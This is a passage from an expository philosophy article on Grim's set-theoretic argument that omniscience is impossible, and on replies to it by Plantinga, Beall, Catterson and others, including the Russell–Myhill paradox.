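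Grim extends his argument from sets to omniscience by adding the premise that everything an omniscient being knew would form a set containing every truth. He aims the conclusion partly at Alvin Plantinga, who had defended Anselm's argument that God is the greatest possible being. Critics had parodied Anselm with a similar argument for a greatest possible island. Plantinga replied that an island could always have more palm trees, whereas knowledge has a maximum. If Grim is right, this reply fails because knowledge has no maximum either.

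### Whether "all truths" must refer to a set

Plantinga and Grim argued about this in a series of letters, published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (1993). Plantinga began by agreeing that there is probably no set of all truths, but he asked why a being would need one to know every truth. It makes sense to say that every proposition is either true or not true, even if there is no set of all propositions.

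Grim replied that logicians explain the word "every" using a domain, a set of things the word covers. If no set contains all propositions, logic has no interpretation of "every proposition", and therefore no interpretation of "God knows every true proposition".

Plantinga thought this reversed the order of explanation, because the usual account, that "everything is F" is true if every member of the domain is F, already uses the word "every". He also thought it gets the meaning wrong. Suppose all the dogs that actually exist are good-natured. If there had also been some bad-tempered dogs, "All dogs are good-natured" would have been false, even if each of the actual dogs had still been good-natured. So the sentence does not just mean that this dog is good-natured, and that one, and so on through the set of actual dogs.

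Mathematicians also make general statements about things that do not form a set. Catterson's *Truth without truths* (2023) gives the example "Every set can be well-ordered", which holds in standard set theory although that theory has no set of all sets. Cantor's theorem is also a statement about every set, so Grim could not use it if general statements needed a set as their domain. His premise that an omniscient being's knowledge would form a set therefore lacks support.

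### The argument restated with properties

Grim also gave a version of the argument that does not mention sets. Suppose some property T belongs to all truths and nothing else, and call the things that have it t's. Suppose also that some relation pairs each t with a property that applies either to at least one t or to nothing, and never pairs two t's with the same property. Let D be the property of being a t that lacks the property paired with it.

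If some t were paired with D, that t would have D exactly when it lacked D. So no t is paired with D, and there are more such properties than t's. There is also a separate truth about each property, such as the truth that it is a property. So there are more truths than t's, which means that some truths lack T.

Plantinga accepted that one can state the argument without sets, but denied that D has to exist. The argument needs a general principle that a property like D exists for every pairing. If we pair each property with itself, the principle implies that there is a property of not applying to oneself, which leads to Grelling's paradox, with properties in place of adjectives. So there was already reason to doubt the principle.

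He also pointed out that the argument has no special connection with God. If we cannot speak of everything, we cannot say that everything is identical to itself or that there are no married bachelors.

Grim answered that rejecting D doesn't remove the problem. If D is not a property, it is at least a condition that things can meet, and there is a separate truth about each condition. The argument can then be repeated with conditions in place of properties. However, if conditions can all be written down, there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers, and there are enough truths for each condition to have its own. If they include conditions that nobody could write down, Plantinga can doubt that the required condition exists, just as he doubted D.

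Grim also asked for a rule for deciding which diagonal properties to reject, since mathematicians rely on similar constructions in many theorems, including Gödel's. He suspected that any proposed rule would face a counterexample constructed in its own terms. Plantinga had no such rule. He chose to give up whichever premise had the least intuitive support, and he found it much less obvious that D exists than that every proposition is either true or not true. He admitted that this had a drawback, because it does seem as if there should be such a property.

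### A conclusion that cannot be stated

Plantinga next objected that Grim's position defeats itself. Grim seems to conclude that no proposition is about all propositions. But that conclusion is about all propositions, so if it were true, it would not exist.

Plantinga extended this objection to the premises. Any argument for Grim's conclusion seems to need at least one premise about all propositions. If the argument were sound, its conclusion would be true, so that premise would not exist and could not be true. But a sound argument has only true premises, so no argument for the conclusion is sound. Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work".

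Grim tried two ways around this problem. One was to conclude only that the concept of a proposition about all propositions is incoherent, like the concept of a round square. Plantinga replied that if this means no proposition could fit the concept, it is again a claim about all propositions. Grim preferred the second way, which was to draw no conclusion of his own and just lead believers in omniscience into contradiction.

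In 2000, Grim wrote that he had come to have "the gravest second thoughts" about this part of his work. His doubts concerned the rule that one may assert the negation of any supposition that leads to contradiction. He now held that this rule fails when the supposition and its negation both use the same incoherent concept. These doubts did not make him more hopeful about omniscience.

Grim argued that even if nobody can state a general conclusion, the reasoning still works as a "logic bomb", which one can use to derive a contradiction from any claim that a particular being is omniscient.

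Lembke objects that a critic must deny that there is a totality of truths in order to show what is wrong with saying that God knows them all. This objection is unconvincing, because a critic can expose a contradiction in someone's beliefs without having a view of their own.

Lembke's other objection is stronger. The same method would also refute "All existing things exist" and the atheist's claim that nothing is omniscient, since both claims are about everything. If the method refutes obvious truths, one of its assumptions is probably false.

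Plantinga also objected that an argument against a single claim, such as "God knows every truth", still has premises about all propositions, such as the premise that some pairing covers them all. Grim answered in 2000 that only the believer has to accept these premises. That is correct, but a believer who rejects the diagonal premise, as Plantinga does, does not reach the contradiction.

### Truths in the plural

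Several philosophers have suggested that truths are many things that do not together make up one thing. Lembke quotes Richard Cartwright's example of the cookies in a jar. There may well be a set of those cookies, but we can talk about them without assuming that the set exists as an additional object. Keith Simmons and the logician D. A. Martin made similar suggestions. On this view, God knows the truths, but there need not be a set of them.

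Catterson thinks this is not enough for traditional theism. A God who chose which world to create would have compared whole worlds, perhaps for their harmony, and judgements about a whole do not reduce to judgements about its parts. One could reply that a person can judge that some musicians play well together without treating the group as an object in addition to its members.

Grim's more direct answer is to restate his argument in the plural. He argues that for any truths, such as those a particular being knows, there are more truths about one or more of them than there are truths among them. Speaking of truths as "many" rather than as a set therefore does not answer him. But the plural version makes it easier to see that he also assumes different selections of truths always yield different truths.

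### Different truths from different sets: the Russell–Myhill result

Bertrand Russell discovered a problem with this assumption, which he described in an appendix to *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903). The logician John Myhill rediscovered it in 1958. For any truths, there is the further truth that all of them are true, which we can call their summary. We can also call one or more truths a "group", without assuming that they form a set. The argument supposes that different groups always have different summaries.

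1. Some summaries are not in the group they summarise. For example, the truth that "snow is white" and "grass is green" are both true is neither of those two truths.
2. Let R be the group of all such summaries, and let r be the summary of R.
3. If r is not in R, then r is a summary that is not in the group it summarises. So r is in R.
4. If r is in R, then r summarises some group that it is not in. Since different groups have different summaries, that group is R. So r is not in R.

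Both cases are impossible. Lampert and Waldrop state Grim's argument in this form, which they take from Christopher Menzel, so they do not need Cantor's theorem. In their version truths form a set, and one can avoid the contradiction by denying that there is such a set. The plural version leaves no such escape, so at least one of these claims is false:

- We can speak of all truths at once.
- For any condition that some truths meet, we can speak of exactly the truths that meet it, and they have a summary.
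- Different groups of truths always have different summaries.

None of these claims mentions God or knowledge, so atheists also have to give up at least one of them. Grim's argument counts against omniscience only if the first claim is the one to give up.

Beall (2000), in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, proposes denying that different sets of truths always yield different truths. The proposal relies on a theory, associated with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that identifies a proposition with a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each possible world. On this theory, two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition.

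Suppose it is raining and windy. One group contains two truths, "it is raining" and "it is windy". Another contains only the truth "it is raining and windy". The summaries of these groups are true in exactly the same worlds, so on this theory the summaries are the same truth. Step 4 then fails, because r may summarise both R and some other group.

The theory also blocks Grim's original argument. Truths about which members a set has hold in every possible world, so under the theory they are all one truth, which Grim counted many times. He had tried to avoid this by joining each to an ordinary truth such as "snow is white". But "snow is white, and t belongs to this set" is true in the same worlds as "snow is white", so this adds no new truths.

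A drawback of the theory is that it allows only one necessary truth. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there is no largest prime number" express the same proposition, so anyone who knows the first also knows the second. This would make no difference to an omniscient being, which knows both anyway, but it is a strange account of what people know. Beall thinks that the theory can be defended and that its answer to Grim is a reason to take it more seriously.

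A theist does not have to accept the whole theory. If the first two claims on the list are true, the proof itself shows that some different groups have the same summary. But without a theory like Stalnaker's, the theist has no explanation of why they do.

### Other theories of sets and collections

Another response keeps a set of all truths but changes the theory of sets. Willard Van Orman Quine's system New Foundations, published in 1937, has a set of everything. It guarantees a set for a condition only if one can assign levels to the condition's variables so that every set is one level above its members. Cantor's diagonal condition, "x does not belong to f(x)", breaks this rule because a function in the system pairs things of the same level, but f(x) must be one level above x for x to belong to it. Gary Mar therefore proposed New Foundations as an answer to Grim.

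Quine regretted that his system does not allow mathematical induction for every condition. Grim thinks the system has a worse philosophical problem. The truths that meet the diagonal condition would still exist, but no truth would be about exactly those truths. According to Grim, Simmons once defended something like this in a talk. Simmons's published reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, uses levels of sets instead. Grim repeats his objection that dividing truths into levels leaves no way to speak of all of them.

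Lembke draws a more modest conclusion from systems such as New Foundations. Standard set theory shows only that a set of everything is incompatible with its own axioms. To show that no such set is possible, Grim would also have to show that these axioms are the right ones, which mathematicians have not settled.

Some set theories also have "proper classes", collections that cannot belong to any other collection. If all truths formed a proper class, the problem of a larger collection would not arise. Grim finds this artificial, because the collection of what God knows should belong to the class of things known by existing beings, which a proper class cannot do.

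Luna Cabañero (2012), in *Grim's arguments against omniscience and indefinite extensibility*, argues that the set argument depends on Platonism about mathematics, the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. The alternative is to treat truths as "indefinitely extensible". Whenever someone forms a collection of truths, they can use it to specify a truth outside it, so there is never a finished collection of all truths for Grim's argument to start from. Luna Cabañero also suggests defining an omniscient being without generalising over this unfinished collection.

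This approach may be awkward for theists who agree with Aquinas that God sees everything together. They would have to explain how God can know truths all at once if those truths never form a completed whole.

Grim himself has worked with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher on a new kind of collection, the "plenum", in which every part corresponds to a different member. Cantor's theorem rules this out for sets. Lembke quotes Grim and Rescher's statement that the theorem "affords no sufficient ground for deeming such mega-collectivities impossible", and takes it as a sign that Grim had retreated.

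In a later paper, Grim still holds that omniscience is impossible within any logic we have. A logic that allowed plena would have to give up the principle that, for every proposition, either it or its negation is true, the principle that they are never both true, or both principles. Catterson adds that in Rescher and Grim's theory it is indeterminate whether some propositions belong to the plenum of all truths. As a result, "God knows every truth" would be neither true nor false, even if God existed.

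### Truth as something that cannot be counted

Catterson proposes instead that there is no definite number of truths. The word "dog" has a standard for what counts as one dog, but "water" has no such standard, because half a cup of water is also water, and so is a quarter of a cup. If "truth" is more like "water" than like "dog", the question of how many truths there are has no answer, and Grim cannot make his comparison of numbers.

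Catterson's reason is that propositions represent the world in much the same way as pictures. In a perfectly detailed picture of a llama called Fernando, each half represents half of him, and smaller portions represent smaller parts. Catterson holds that each portion presents something as being a certain way, so it can be true or false and is itself a proposition. Since one can divide the picture in many ways, there is no correct way to count the propositions in it.

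An omniscient being would then know a single, perfectly accurate representation of everything that exists, and would not need to know a vast number of separate truths. Similarly, a painting of George Washington crossing the Delaware shows the river and the boats without being made up of separate paintings of each.

One objection is that pictures seem unable to represent negations or alternatives, such as that there is no llama in the garden or that Fernando is either inside or outside. Catterson replies that abstract representations need not look like what they represent. For example, one can represent "P or Q" by combining the possible worlds where P is true with those where Q is true. But it is less clear that every part of such a representation is a proposition, as Catterson's argument requires.

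If the single representation exists, it is one of the things that exist, so it has to represent itself, as Royce's map of England did. The map had to show only places, but an omniscient being would also know about sets, and there are more sets of points than there are points on the map to represent them. Catterson's view therefore depends on the claim that nobody can count the parts of the representation, even when they represent separate sets.

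The proposal also does not easily explain ordinary reasoning. Logicians treat "Fernando is a llama" and "all llamas are mammals" as two premises from which a third proposition follows. Catterson accepts that people divide truth into pieces when they think and speak, and holds that sentences pick out different parts of a single whole.

### Weaker definitions of omniscience

A theist might hope to avoid the argument by weakening the definition of omniscience. Bringsjord suggested that a being is omniscient if it knows everything it could possibly know. God might then be omniscient without knowing, for example, what it is like to be ignorant. Grim replies that his argument relies only on truths about which sets contain which truths, and that there is no reason why God could not know those. He adds that tomato juice would be omniscient by this definition, since it cannot know anything and so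 knows everything it could know.

Plantinga suggested defining omniscience as the greatest possible perfection of knowledge, without referring to all propositions. Grim replied that if there is always more to know than any body of knowledge contains, then no body of knowledge is the greatest. Plantinga accepted that this might be so.

Lampert and Waldrop also apply the set argument to the view that God knows only what he is able to know, and to definitions of omniscience that exclude truths about what is happening now or first-person truths, such as what Jones knows when he knows that he himself is in the hospital.

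Their argument uses only trivial truths of the form "this is identical to itself", such as 2 = 2. Suppose there were a set of all such truths. Each of its subsets is also identical to itself, which gives another truth of the same kind. If different subsets always give different truths, the reasoning about summaries leads to a contradiction, so there is no such set. These truths involve no point of view or moment in time, and God could know them all, so none of the restrictions excludes them.

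The argument also applies to open theists who hold that some propositions about the future are neither true nor false, because they still think that God knows every truth. But it has the same weakness as Grim's argument, since it counts against these views only if what God knows must form a set. Theists who deny this can answer the argument without weakening their definition of omniscience. Giving up God's knowledge of future choices does not help theists who accept it.
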